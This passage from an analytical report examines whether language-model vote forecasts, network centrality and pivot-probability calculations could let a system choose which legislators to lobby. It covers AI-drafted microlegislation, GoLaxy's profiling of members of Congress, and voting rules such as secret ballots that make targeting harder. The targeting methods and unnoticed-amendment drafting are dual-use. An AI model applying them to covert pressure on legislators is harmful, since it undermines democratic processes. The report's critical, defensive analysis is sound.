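Four other tests did include a simple rule. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, covered 47 votes and 710 members in 2024. They gave a language model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. They also gave it speeches by the groups' representatives before the vote, with identifying names removed. They measured performance with the F1 score. For each kind of vote, this combines the share of the model's predictions that were correct with the share of actual votes that it correctly identified.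 The weighted version gives more common kinds of vote more influence on the total.

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave several models a speech by a member of the European Parliament and asked how that member voted on the subject. Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, estimated Swiss MPs' left-right positions instead of their votes. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, predicted which of 99 AI bills would pass. The table compares each test's program with its simple rule.

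| Test | What the program predicted | Program's score | Simple rule | Rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutner and colleagues | Votes in the European Parliament (weighted F1) | 0.793 | Everyone votes in favour | 0.666 |
| Yang and colleagues | Votes of members who had spoken (accuracy) | 84.2% | Everyone votes with their group's majority | 88.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Positions of 225 Swiss members (average error, so lower is better) | 0.58 | Each member sits at the party's average | 0.30 |
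| Le and colleagues | Passage of bills (average of accuracy on passed and failed bills) | 0.89 | Judge only by whether the bill is in the US Congress | 0.86 |

Kreutner and colleagues beat a weak baseline, which predicts that every member votes yes and so ignores party. About 77% of the votes in their data were in favour. In a test with a smaller model, giving it only a member's name and national party worked almost as well as giving it the full description.

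Yang and colleagues used a much stronger rule, which predicts that each member will vote with the majority of their European group. Members of the same group voted together 95.29% of the time on average, and the rule was right 88.3% of the time on the test data, which over-represented votes against. They treat this accuracy as a soft upper limit, because the rule assumes that the forecaster already knows the group's position on each vote. In practice a lobbyist often knows it, since the groups' representatives explain their positions in the debate, so a model has to beat the rule to add anything to what the lobbyist knows.

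The 84.2% also depended on the member having spoken. When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches, the same model, GPT-4o, got 50.4% right on data where half the votes were in favour, about the same as chance. With the speeches, it was mostly recognising a position the member had already stated, so the method doesn't help with members who stay silent. The model also made mistakes when members used irony, such as taking the remark "Of course, the Commission never makes mistakes" as support for the proposal.

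The Swiss comparison slightly favors the party averages over the language model, because the averages come from the same voting records that define the right answers. But anyone following a sitting parliament has such records. The model also had trouble distinguishing Social Democrats from one another, and a party average leaves out differences within a party.

Predicting whether a bill passes can be easier than predicting who votes for it. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) used more than five million voting records from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its program predicted individual votes with 78% to 85% precision and correctly predicted the fate of 82% to 84% of bills. These figures mean little without the share of bills that pass. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues,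 2025) examined 13 bills that reached a House vote. Twelve passed, so always predicting passage would have been right 92% of the time.

Language models can predict individual choices better than party labels when nobody enforces a party line. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on the choices of Brazilian volunteers, who had no party whip, between policy proposals from the two main presidential candidates' 2022 programmes. The models predicted a person's other choices better than the assumption that left-wing and right-wing voters always prefer their own candidate's proposals.

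### When 92% isn't enough

A program that is right 92% of the time gets about 35 of the House's 435 votes wrong. If the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, many would cancel, and the predicted number of yes votes would typically be off by about six, the square root of 35. Six votes is more than the margin in either of the House's votes on the 2025 tax and spending bill.

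If such a program predicts 221 votes for a bill that needs 218, and its typical error is six votes, the bill has about a 28% chance of failing and each member has about a 6% chance of being pivotal. The errors may also not cancel out, because members under the same pressure tend to defect together. If 35 members of one party unexpectedly defected, the forecast would be off by 35 votes.

A program can even be less accurate and still be much more useful to a party whip. Suppose 22 of 435 members are about to break with their party. A rule that predicts the party line for everyone is right about the other 413, for an accuracy of 94.9%, but finds none of the 22. A second program flags 23 likely defectors, 11 of whom do defect. It is right about those 11 and 401 loyal members, for an accuracy of 94.7%.

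The European results suggest that real prediction errors are concentrated among defectors. Kreutner and colleagues correctly predicted the positions of the centre-left and liberal groups in most cases, and most errors for those groups involved members who voted against their group. For groups on the far left and far right, their model often got the group's position wrong. The simulated parties were also slightly more united than the real ones.

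The models did worse on abstentions, which made up about 6% of the votes. The best model almost never predicted one. Another predicted more of them, but only 13% of its predicted abstentions were correct, and it found fewer than 10% of the real ones. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that a simulated politician faces no consequences for a vote, whereas a real one may abstain to avoid offending either the European group or the national party that selects candidates. Failing to predict who will abstain matters in a close vote, such as the May vote on the 2025 tax bill, when all three members who voted neither yes nor no were pivotal.

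Helm and colleagues tried to predict defections directly. They collected more than three million tweets by members of Congress and had ChatGPT write 20 questions about each of 13 bills. The language model Llama 3 then answered the questions with tweets in each member's name, using the member's real tweets as a guide. The program placed members with similar answers close together on a map and predicted each vote from the nearest members whose votes were known. Its median accuracy across the bills was 87%.

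This procedure needs some votes on a bill before it can predict the others, so it can't forecast the first vote. It did worse than the party-line rule on some bills, including the American Rescue Plan, the Democrats' large pandemic relief bill of 2021. It did better on bills where many members crossed party lines, the ones where a lobbyist most needs help.

Helm and colleagues gave each senator a flip score for bills that had passed the House and were waiting in the Senate. A senator scores higher the closer they are on the map to a House member of the same party who voted against the party. Across four bills, senators with higher scores crossed party lines more often.

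Four bills are a very small test, and part of the pattern could be predicted without a language model. If no House member of a party votes against the party, all of its senators get a score of zero. No House Republican broke with the party on the American Rescue Plan, and no Republican senator voted for it. A lobbyist could have made the same prediction from the House's roll call. The time available to use the score also varied widely, from one day between the two chambers' votes on one bill to 364 days on another.

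Ideal points can mislead about the same members. *B-Call* (2025), a method that also measures how consistently members vote with their group, gives the example of Thomas Massie. Standard estimates place this libertarian Republican closer to the centre than his views suggest. When he votes against his party because a bill isn't conservative enough, he votes alongside Democrats, and the model scores those votes as moderate. An advocate who trusted the estimate would offer Massie a compromise, which he probably doesn't want.

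### When the model already knows the result

Researchers usually test these programs on votes that have already happened. If a language model was trained on news from 2025, its training data probably includes reports that Lisa Murkowski voted for the tax bill, so it could repeat her vote instead of forecasting it. This problem, called temporal leakage, makes a model look better at forecasting than it is.

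Li and colleagues took their members' profiles from March 2024 versions of Wikipedia pages, which postdate most of the votes in their data. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, also after many of the votes. To check for leakage, Li and colleagues replaced names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.8%. Swapping the names of members with opposing views lowered it to 90.1%. These tests show that the model wasn't relying on names, but it could still have recognised a famous bill from its contents.

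Kreutner and colleagues took a better precaution by choosing a version of Llama 3 whose stated training period ended before the first vote, in January 2024. They point out that they can't verify that date and that the model's training data may have covered similar earlier proposals. In Le and colleagues' test of bill passage, a system that combined several agents' work scored 0.96, compared with the 0.89 in the table. But 64% of the bills were older than the models it used, so the score may partly reflect memorized outcomes.

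Restricting a model's web search to documents dated before the event doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, studied 2,769 forecasting questions on many subjects. They split each model's explanation into individual claims, checked when each claim first became public, and weighted the claims by their influence on the prediction, using the formula behind the Shapley–Shubik index with claims in place of voters.

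The answers to 827 of the questions became known only after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But when the models used date-filtered search, claims based on later information carried 17% to 19% of the weight in their predictions. Date filters can let later information through because web pages often have unreliable dates and people edit them after publication.

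Leakage inflates scores more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to rank shares by their returns during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, as if it were December 2019. Their method for filtering out later information lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.613. The score barely changed for US Supreme Court rulings, because most of the useful evidence exists before the decision.

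Votes probably fall between these cases. A party's position is often public well before a vote, like the precedents behind a court ruling, but a late defection can be a surprise. If so, leakage would inflate scores most for the members a targeter cares about. Zhang and colleagues didn't test votes, so this is a guess.

### Simulating a whole legislature

Some researchers simulate the process that leads to a vote as well as the vote itself. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) had four small open language models play legislators, committee chairs, officials and interest groups in settings based on seven countries. They wrote 100 fictional bills. A committee of nine could reject each bill or change its scale. Interest groups then briefed selected legislators, officials negotiated the budget, and the groups offered campaign money for votes. Finally, the legislators debated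 and voted.

Onami and colleagues then reran the simulation, removing one element at a time. The table shows how often this changed whether a bill became law, and how each element affected the share of bills enacted in the four models.

| Element removed | Bills whose fate changed | Effect of having the element on the share enacted, in points (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Party discipline | 29% | −11.6 to +20.1 |
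| District interests | 20% | −10.1 to +9.7 |
| Committees | 18% | −20.6 to +3.1 |
| Interest groups' money and briefings | 17% | −5.3 to +11.4 |
| Interest groups' briefings only | 16% | −1.1 to +5.9 |
| Budget negotiations with officials | 16% | −1.3 to +5.3 |

The simulation can't establish that party discipline matters almost twice as much as lobbying for real laws, because the bills are invented and there are no real results to compare with the simulated ones. Party discipline also helped bills pass in two models and hurt them in the other two. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some bills may have passed or failed by chance, and the gaps between the lower rows are too small to rank them.

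The designers' assumptions also shape the results. Onami and colleagues gave legislators elected by districts a payoff that weighted district interests at 70% and the party's position at 30%, and gave those elected from party lists no district interests. The party-list legislators then followed the party line in 94% to 100% of their votes. This shows that the models can follow instructions, but it is not evidence of how strong party discipline is in Germany or Japan. In a separate test on elections in the seven countries, the best-performing model identified the party that won the most seats in only two.

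The simulated lobbying was especially unlike the field experiments, in which Camp and colleagues found that real lobbyists had little or no effect on pending bills. In one model, about 90% of legislators briefed by groups that would gain from a bill voted for it, compared with about 30% of those briefed by groups that would lose. The groups chose whom to brief, so the gap may be partly because they picked legislators who already agreed with them.

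Le and colleagues found another reason to distrust simulated persuasion. They replayed 121 cases in which one simulated organisation had made a proposal and a second had accepted it. Without the proposal, the second organisation took the proposed action 5.8% of the time. A persuasive message raised this to 35.5%, but listing the action as an option raised it to 40.5%. The arguments added nothing beyond this, so a lobbyist who rehearsed a pitch on simulated legislators could easily mistake the effect of mentioning an idea for the effect of arguing for it.

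Le and colleagues asked three models to forecast who would gain or lose from a policy. Each model did better when it considered all the affected groups together than when a separate agent handled each group.

### Would stronger models do better?

Many of these tests used models that are now far behind the best. In *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the role-playing method of Li and colleagues with three small models on a different set of recorded votes. The method scored between 42 and 44 out of 100 on a measure that gives yes and no votes equal weight. A coin flip would score about 50 if the two were equally common. The scores aren't comparable with the 92% accuracy on the House data, but they suggest that how well the method works depends heavily on the model.

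Liu and colleagues did better with their own program, which scored between 44 and 56. It combines a member's record on related bills with a network showing who votes alike. With one of the models, the network helped more than the record did. Removing the network lowered the score from 56 to 39, while removing the record lowered it to 46.

Model size mattered in Europe too. In Yang and colleagues' test, a small Llama model got 67% of votes right, compared with GPT-4o's 84%. Today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes with irony and could read far more of a member's record. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily beat the party average. In the Swiss test, GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, had an average error of 0.61 even after seeing three worked examples, about twice the error of the party average.

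The newest models are hard to test fairly because few votes have taken place since their training data ended. Kreutner and colleagues had to use an older model for this reason. Publishing predictions before each vote and scoring them afterwards would avoid the problem. Ideally, the predictions would include a probability for every member, and members who break with their party would be scored separately. Such a test would also show whether members given a 30% chance of voting yes do so about 30% of the time, which anyone calculating the chance that a member is pivotal needs to know.

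Even a program that made perfect use of public records would lack some of the information that decides close votes, such as the whips' private counts and the concessions that leaders have yet to offer. To forecast Murkowski's vote in 2025, it would have had to predict how her negotiations with her party's leaders would end.

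## How could a system choose which legislators to approach?

To choose which legislators a lobbyist should approach, a system would have to forecast every member's vote and also estimate how often each vote decides the result, how far an approach would move each member, and what each approach would cost.

### Ranking members by gain

In the ferry example, the gain from approaching a member was the chance that the member is pivotal multiplied by the rise in the member's probability of voting yes. Both figures were guesses. A system would use forecasts instead, then divide each gain by the cost of the approach and rank the members.

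Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to pass a bill. Two members will certainly vote yes and one will certainly vote no. Abara has a 50% chance of voting yes and Brandt has a 90% chance. The bill fails only if both vote no, so it has a 95% chance of passing.

Brandt is the better target, although a lobbyist looking for an undecided member would go to Abara. Abara is pivotal only when Brandt votes no (a 10% chance), while Brandt is pivotal whenever Abara votes no (a 50% chance). Raising Brandt's chance of voting yes by ten points therefore helps five times as much as raising Abara's by ten points. If the forecast is wrong and Brandt's true chance of voting yes is 40%, Abara becomes the better target.

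| Brandt's true chance of voting yes | Chance that Abara is pivotal | Chance that Brandt is pivotal | Gain from 10 more points for Abara | Gain from 10 more points for Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 6 points | 5 points |

Brandt's chance of being pivotal is the same in both rows because it depends only on how Abara votes. The error about Brandt instead changes the value of approaching Abara. A lobbyist who thinks the two rows are equally likely should still choose Brandt, because that choice loses one point if the true figure is 40%, while choosing Abara loses four points if it is 90%.

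Members close to certainty are also harder to move further. In the model that analysts use to estimate ideal points, a push that raises Abara from 50% to 60% would raise Brandt only from 90% to 93.7%. Pushing Brandt would still add more to the bill's chance of passing, 1.9 points compared with 1.0 for Abara. But if reaching Brandt took three times as much staff time, the lobbyist would gain more by spending that time on Abara.

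An opponent of the bill would calculate the effect of lowering each legislator's probability of voting yes. Lowering Abara's by 50 points, to zero, cuts the bill's chance of passing from 95% to 90%. Lowering Brandt's by 50 points cuts it to 70%, so an opponent's best target can be a supporter whom everyone considers safe.

The method that computes power indices by adding one member at a time also works with forecast vote probabilities, and it gives the chance that the other members fall exactly one vote short. A laptop can do this for all 435 members of the House in seconds. The hard part is forecasting those probabilities accurately.

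### Sanders and Schneier's design

Sanders and Schneier propose two ways to represent a legislature as data from which a program could learn those inputs. The first is a graph, a network of points joined by lines. A point can stand for a senator, a lobbyist, a voter or a bill, and a line for a relationship, such as a shared committee or a record of private meetings. Each point and line has a list of numbers attached, for example a member's seniority or how often two people talk. The second is a sequence, which lists events such as hearings, meetings and votes in order, with the people involved and what followed.

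| Data | What the program would predict | How a lobbyist could use the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Whether a bill passes, given who is connected to whom | Find the state where a bill has the best chance, or judge whether a new working relationship would help |
| Graph | Relationships missing from the data | Reach a member through someone the member already talks to |
| Graph | A member's unstated position, from the positions of people around them | Find members who might be persuadable |
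| Graph | Which features best explain past votes | Choose a strategy for a group of members who vote alike |
| Sequence | The result of a series of events | Estimate whether a sponsor would withdraw a bill after a lobbyist's call |
| Sequence | The next event | Compare different orders of action |
| Sequence | Who influences whom, from the timing of votes and co-sponsorships | Build the graph |

Some of these predictions could also help a hostile user put covert pressure on members.

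Sanders and Schneier estimate that a program needs to train on hundreds of points to predict a point's features, thousands of lines to predict missing lines, and thousands of whole graphs to predict outcomes. They knew of no dataset built for this purpose, but someone could start building one from public records of committee seats, votes, co-sponsorships and hearings.

The House took more than 7,500 votes from 2005 to 2014, according to *Influencing Connected Legislators* (Battaglini and Patacchini, 2018). But most votes aren't close, and the same members appear repeatedly, so the records contain far fewer examples of one member deciding a bill's outcome.

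Sanders and Schneier name other obstacles. A program trained on decades of gun control debates may fail on a newer subject such as cybersecurity, though researchers have methods for carrying lessons from one subject to another. A deep neural network may find a useful pattern that nobody can interpret. Some programs appear to solve a task but fail on realistic cases. Politics may also be hard to manipulate, since generations of clever people have tried and often failed. Sanders and Schneier therefore expected the nearer threat to be human operators who use AI for narrow jobs, such as searching a large collection of leaked messages.

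The calculation also requires an estimate of how an approach changes a legislator's behavior, but most of these methods estimate only what tends to happen after one. Lobbyists mostly contact their allies, so data on past contacts would show that sponsors who met a lobbyist usually stayed loyal to the bill. A program trained on that data could easily attribute their loyalty to the meeting, even though they were already loyal.

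Random assignment would solve this problem, but legislatures are small. Suppose a researcher approached a random half of the House before a vote in which each member was equally likely to vote yes or no. The difference in support between the two halves would have a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish a five-point effect from no effect.

Sanders and Schneier suggest that a system could instead practise on a simulated legislature and learn by trial and error which actions work. But simulated members have so far been much easier to lobby than real ones, so the system would learn how to persuade simulated members, not necessarily real ones.

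### Members who influence other members

Cues between members can change the ranking of targets. Suppose Abara and Brandt share an office, and Brandt's chance of voting yes moves four points for every five that Abara's moves, about the rate Zelizer estimated for suitemates. Raising Abara's chance from 50% to 55% then raises Brandt's from 90% to 94%. Because Brandt moves too, the bill's chance of passing rises by 2.3 points instead of 0.5, which makes Abara a good target.

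In a larger group, influence can travel through several people. Katz–Bonacich centrality is a score that accounts for this:

Centrality of a member = 1 + a × the sum of the centralities of everyone linked to that member

Here *a* measures how strongly each member affects the next. A link to a well-connected member raises the score more than a link to an isolated one.

*Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) analyzes a game in which people choose how hard to work and gain more from working when those linked to them work hard too. Each person's effort is proportional to their centrality in the network. The key player is the person whose removal would reduce the group's total effort the most. In a legislature, the closest equivalent to removal would be a bill's supporter no longer working for it.

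The key player need not be the most central one. In one example, one person connects two groups of five. The members of each group are all linked to one another, and the connector is linked to two people in each group. The table gives each person's centrality and how much the total for all eleven people would fall without that person.

| Person | Links | Centrality (a = 0.1) | Fall in total (a = 0.1) | Centrality (a = 0.2) | Fall in total (a = 0.2) |
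|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The connector | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Each of the four people linked to the connector | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Each of the other six | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The key player is one of the people with five links when influence is weak, but the connector when influence is strong, because without that person no influence passes between the groups. An analyst who doesn't know how strong influence is can't tell which ranking applies. *How to Determine Key Players when Spillovers are Large* (Zenou, 2025) shows that the differences between players, and so the ranking, disappear once influence is strong enough.

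These scores measure a member's effect on a group's total effort, but a bill needs a fixed number of votes. A member could be the key player in a network and still not be pivotal if everyone they can influence already supports the bill.

Battaglini and Patacchini modeled voting in a legislature whose members are connected in a social network. Two interest groups with equal budgets promise donations in return for votes. Members care about the money, the result, and voting the way their friends do. As the chamber grows, each member's chance of being pivotal approaches zero, so members give the result less weight. Each group then does best by spending more on members with higher centrality in the network.

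This differs from the advice to approach Brandt because the groups in their main model try to win as many votes as possible, while the lobbyist in the committee example wants to pass a bill. Those groups value a vote beyond the quota as much as any other, but it is worthless to the lobbyist. A pivot probability near zero also poorly describes a vote like the Senate's in July 2025, when 51 people were pivotal.

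To test the model, Battaglini and Patacchini linked House members who graduated from the same institution within eight years of each other. Mike Pompeo attended both West Point and Harvard, so he connected graduates of the two. Members chose their schools long before they entered Congress, so donations can't have created these links. Linked members voted the same way on roll calls slightly more often than otherwise similar pairs, by about 1.2 percentage points.

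Members whose centrality was one standard deviation higher received about $16,000 more from political action committees, through which interest groups donate to candidates. That is about 2% of what an average member received. Committee chairs received roughly $350,000 more than similar members. Battaglini and Patacchini compare the $16,000 to the benefit of belonging to the majority party, but they estimate that benefit at about $114,000.

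Lever (2009), in *A model of political campaigns, lobbying and marketing over social networks*, tested how changes in each House member's donations over time related to the member's centrality in co-sponsorship networks and chance of being pivotal. A rise of one standard deviation in centrality went with about $34,500 more in donations, or 9.4% of the average. The same rise in the chance of being pivotal went with about $22,000 more, or 6%. Donors therefore seem to care about both.

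Co-sponsorship is a political choice, though, so the same ambition or skill may attract both co-sponsors and donors. Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2020) show how much this can matter in *Effectiveness of Connected Legislators*, a study of how effective members were at legislating. Every measure of centrality in the co-sponsorship network was a significant predictor at first, but only the one their theory recommended remained significant after they corrected for how members form these links. Like Fouirnaies's data, the results on donations do not show what the money achieved.

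### Choosing several members at once

The best pair of targets may not include the best single target. In the network of eleven people with strong influence, the connector is the key player, but Ballester and colleagues show that the best pair to remove is one person with five links from each group. Removing that pair would cut the total from 91.7 to 24.4, while removing the connector and one person with five links would cut it only to 35.

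The same difficulty arises when a group wants to win several votes. Suppose it is one vote short on each of six bills, and only three members are open to persuasion. Ito opposes the group on bills 1, 2, 4 and 5, Keane on bills 1, 2 and 3, and Moreau on bills 4, 5 and 6. Winning over Keane and Moreau is enough to pass all six bills. If the group starts with Ito because Ito would settle the most bills, it will still need both Keane and Moreau for bills 3 and 6.

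Christian, Fellows and colleagues, in *On Complexity of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, studied how hard this choice is for a computer. They assumed that the lobby knows every voter's position on every issue and that a voter, once won over, follows the lobby on all of them. The computer must determine whether winning over a fixed number of voters can give the lobby a majority on every issue.

Christian and colleagues proved that the problem is W[2]-complete. No known method for such problems is much better in general than checking every possible set of voters, even when the set is small. There are about 60 billion billion ways to choose ten members from a House of 435. They concluded that lobbying in a direct democracy is close to impossible, and suggested that computational difficulty could protect voting as it protects encrypted messages.

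A problem that is hard in its worst cases can still be easy in most real ones. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda* that a simple method that builds up the set of voters to lobby step by step always finds the best choice when there are at most four issues. They also tested several programs on random data and on real votes, including some from the German parliament, and the results suggest that computers can solve typical cases efficiently.

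Other papers make the problem more realistic. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* lets voters differ in price and gives a fast method for finding a fairly cheap plan. For 20 issues in a chamber of 435, however, the plan is guaranteed only to cost no more than about nine times the minimum. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (2009) assumes that the lobby can change only a voter's probability of voting yes, as is true of real lobbyists. Some versions of that problem can be solved quickly, and others are as hard as the original.

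For a single bill, it is easy to compute which legislators to approach if the lobbyist knows members' prices, because the lobbyist can buy the cheapest extra votes until it has enough. Computational difficulty therefore gives a legislature little protection. The legislature is better protected when the lobbyist doesn't know members' prices and positions, but Christian and colleagues assumed that the lobbyist knows both.

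### Drafting the text as well

A system could also write the legal text that it wants members to adopt. In the essay on microlegislation at Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier divide this work into three steps:

1. Draft the change. A developer could train a language model on past bills and the amendments that members offered to them, and have it write many small changes to a bill. A model that summarises the amended bill could then help predict whether a human reader would notice each change.
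2. Estimate who gains. An economic model would calculate what each change is worth to a company. The calculation would also score the drafts, so that the drafting model could learn to write more profitable ones. Sanders and Schneier consider this step the harder one to automate, because a program must turn legal wording into quantities that the economic model can use.
3. Plan the lobbying. A program would represent legislators, lobbyists and agencies as a graph and estimate how a donation, a news story or an ally's public support would change each member's position.

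Sanders and Schneier illustrate the idea with a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to privacy advocates, but they report that Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. The lobbyists did this without AI, which would let them produce and sort a huge number of such proposals in every state at once.

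The three steps are at different stages of development. Language models can already draft plausible amendments. The third step has the same weakness as the graph methods, because it requires knowing what effect a donation or a news story has. Sanders and Schneier call the full-scale use of such tools in lobbying strategy "theoretical, but plausible".

As with the amendments that McKay studied, a small change needs a willing sponsor before it needs a pivotal voter. If the sponsor can put it into a bill that will pass anyway, its chance of becoming law depends on whether the sponsor agrees, the text survives to the final version, and nobody objects. If the chances of those are 50%, 40% and 90%, the amendment becomes law 18% of the time. A company that could try the same change in ten states, with independent results, would have an 86% chance of succeeding in at least one.

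Scale may matter more than accuracy, because a human firm that knows one statehouse well can only choose among that statehouse's bills, while a system with mediocre forecasts for fifty states could look across all of them for the few bills with the highest gain per dollar. The system would also tend to choose bills for which its forecast was too optimistic, because those would look best.

In their New York Times essay, reprinted at Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier also imagine an AI system using this kind of search to find members who have real influence over party leaders but a low public profile, so few other lobbyists compete for their attention. The idea fits the economics of vote buying, but members mostly influence leaders in private, and a program working from public records would have trouble detecting that influence.

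### What companies and governments already have

Companies already sell lobbyists vote forecasts and stakeholder maps, which show the people and organisations with an interest in a bill. One vendor claims 95% accuracy in its marketing. Like the accuracy figures from academic tests, this figure means little without the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for comparison.

The most detailed public evidence of a state-linked company profiling legislators concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese firm founded in 2010 by a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a security researcher sent Vanderbilt University a cache of what appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents. *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), an essay by the Vanderbilt researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson that first ran in the New York Times, reports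 that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of Congress, about a fifth of the total, and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the cache ran to 399 pages and that the 117 were all Republicans, a detail missing from the other accounts. It also says the researchers saw pages about GoLaxy's government relationships disappear from the company's website after the New York Times asked for comment.

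GoLaxy denied the findings, saying that it had not built a network of fake accounts or tools for psychological profiling and was not under the authority of any government agency. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) quotes its statement that its products rely mainly on open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". Relying mainly on open-source data is compatible with the researchers' account, since a company can build a profile of a legislator entirely from public posts.

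The evidence that the documents are genuine is fairly good. Axios could not verify them independently in August 2025, before they were public (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). But Defense One reports that the New York Times confirmed GoLaxy's efforts through current and former American officials. Vanderbilt has since released the archive, which *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson) presents as a way for journalists and policymakers to examine the evidence themselves.

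There is less evidence that GoLaxy used the profiles. Goldstein and Benson report that in Hong Kong the company searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for opponents of the 2020 national security law and used fake accounts to answer them. They also describe its advice on weakening the Democratic Progressive Party before Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied giving technical support for activities in either place. Its active operations appear to have been confined to the Indo-Pacific, and the documents contained no examples of the conversations its AI personas were supposed to hold.

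The published accounts also don't describe GoLaxy forecasting votes or ranking members by their chance of deciding a bill. The profiles cover people's values, beliefs and vulnerabilities, and the company's method was to shape what its targets and the public read online. At most, such a profile would help with one part of the gain calculation, the change in a member's probability of voting yes. The persuasion experiments on the public suggest it would help only a little.

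No published evidence shows that a GoLaxy profile changed any legislator's position. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told reporters that it "remains unclear" whether AI increases the impact of influence operations. American intelligence agencies tracked foreign influence campaigns before the 2024 election but did not assess how well they worked. Officials said this would have required searching Americans' social media posts, which they considered a threat to free speech.

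## Can voting rules make targeting harder?

A legislature can change the rules that make profiles of its members useful, even though it can't stop a company like GoLaxy from building them from public posts. It can hide members' votes, raise the quota, add a second chamber or choose the decision-makers by lot. Each change makes some kinds of influence harder and others easier.

### Secret ballots

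A secret ballot denies a vote buyer proof that a member voted as agreed. In Dal Bó's nine-member example, secrecy raises the amount a lone buyer must pay from 9 to 50, because the buyer can base payments only on the result. A buyer who stands to gain 60 from the bill would still pay 50.

In *On the buyability of voting bodies*, Morgan and Várdy (2011) also treat secrecy as a rule that forces interest groups to pay for results instead of votes. They find that it protects a voting body well when groups bid against each other, but much less when only one group is buying. Secrecy is therefore weak protection against microlegislation, because a company that wants a small change often has no organised opponent.

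*On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* also finds that a voting body is especially easy to buy when payments can depend on both a member's own vote and the share of members voting yes. A secret ballot hides how each member voted unless the result is unanimous, but it usually reveals the share who voted yes.

Secrecy also leaves a forecasting program with less data to learn from. Analysts estimate ideal points from roll calls, and Sanders and Schneier include voting histories among the facts a program would attach to each member. Without voting histories, a program could still use speeches, donations and party membership, and party alone predicts most votes. But it would have no record of which members break with their party, and those are the members a targeter most needs to find. After the first ballot for chancellor in 2025, the leaders of Friedrich Merz's coalition likewise did not know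 which of their members had not backed him.

A secret ballot can also help an outsider, because members who fear punishment from party leaders can defect safely. A targeter may then face more members who are open to persuasion, but find it harder to identify them.

*The Dark Side of Sunlight* (D'Angelo and Ranalli, 2019) argues for more secrecy in Congress and points out that the ancient Athenians and French parliaments of the early nineteenth century used secret ballots. Italy's parliament still does in some cases. Its lower house made open voting the norm in 1988, after members of the governing parties had repeatedly used secret ballots to defeat their own government's bills.

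### Paying members to stay away

A secret ballot hides how members vote but not whether they turn up. Morgan and Várdy (2012), in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot*, study buyers who pay people to abstain. Suppose four of nine members support a bill, five oppose it, and a majority of those voting decides. In an open vote, a buyer can pass the bill 5 to 4 by paying one opponent to switch. In a secret vote, the buyer can't check whether anyone switched but can see who is absent, and can pass the bill 4 to 3 by paying two lukewarm opponents to stay away.

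In Morgan and Várdy's model, paying for absences is never a vote buyer's best plan under an open ballot. Under a secret ballot, the best plan is to pay lukewarm opponents to stay home and lukewarm supporters to turn up. More people then act against their own preferences than under an open ballot. In their 2009 version, secrecy may even make an election cheaper to buy.

The model describes elections, and a legislator's absence attracts more attention than a voter's. A legislature can also close this loophole by setting the quota as a fixed number of yes votes. If the bill needs five yes votes however many members attend, absent opponents don't help it. The Senate's cloture rule for legislation works this way. A veto override, however, needs two-thirds of those voting, so an opponent who stays away makes the override easier.

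Ballot secrecy protects members only if they trust it. Ascencio and Chang (2025), in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?*, argue that being offered a bribe can make voters doubt that their ballots are secret. A legislator who suspects that the buyer can find out how they voted may vote as promised.

### What Congress changed in the 1970s

Until the 1970s, the House voted on most amendments in the Committee of the Whole, where all representatives meet under looser rules, without recording how individual members voted. Smaller committees usually drafted bills in closed meetings. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 let members request recorded votes on amendments and made open committee meetings the default, and the House introduced electronic voting in 1973. D'Angelo and Ranalli explain that liberal Democrats wanted these changes to weaken conservative committee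 chairs. A member could now refuse a chair by saying that constituents were watching.

D'Angelo and Ranalli argue that the reforms mostly helped lobbyists, who follow votes far more closely than the public does. Between 1971 and 1982, the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 to 2,445. That rise is weak evidence on its own, because D'Angelo and Ranalli also mention a wave of new regulation and the arrival of political action committees in the same period.

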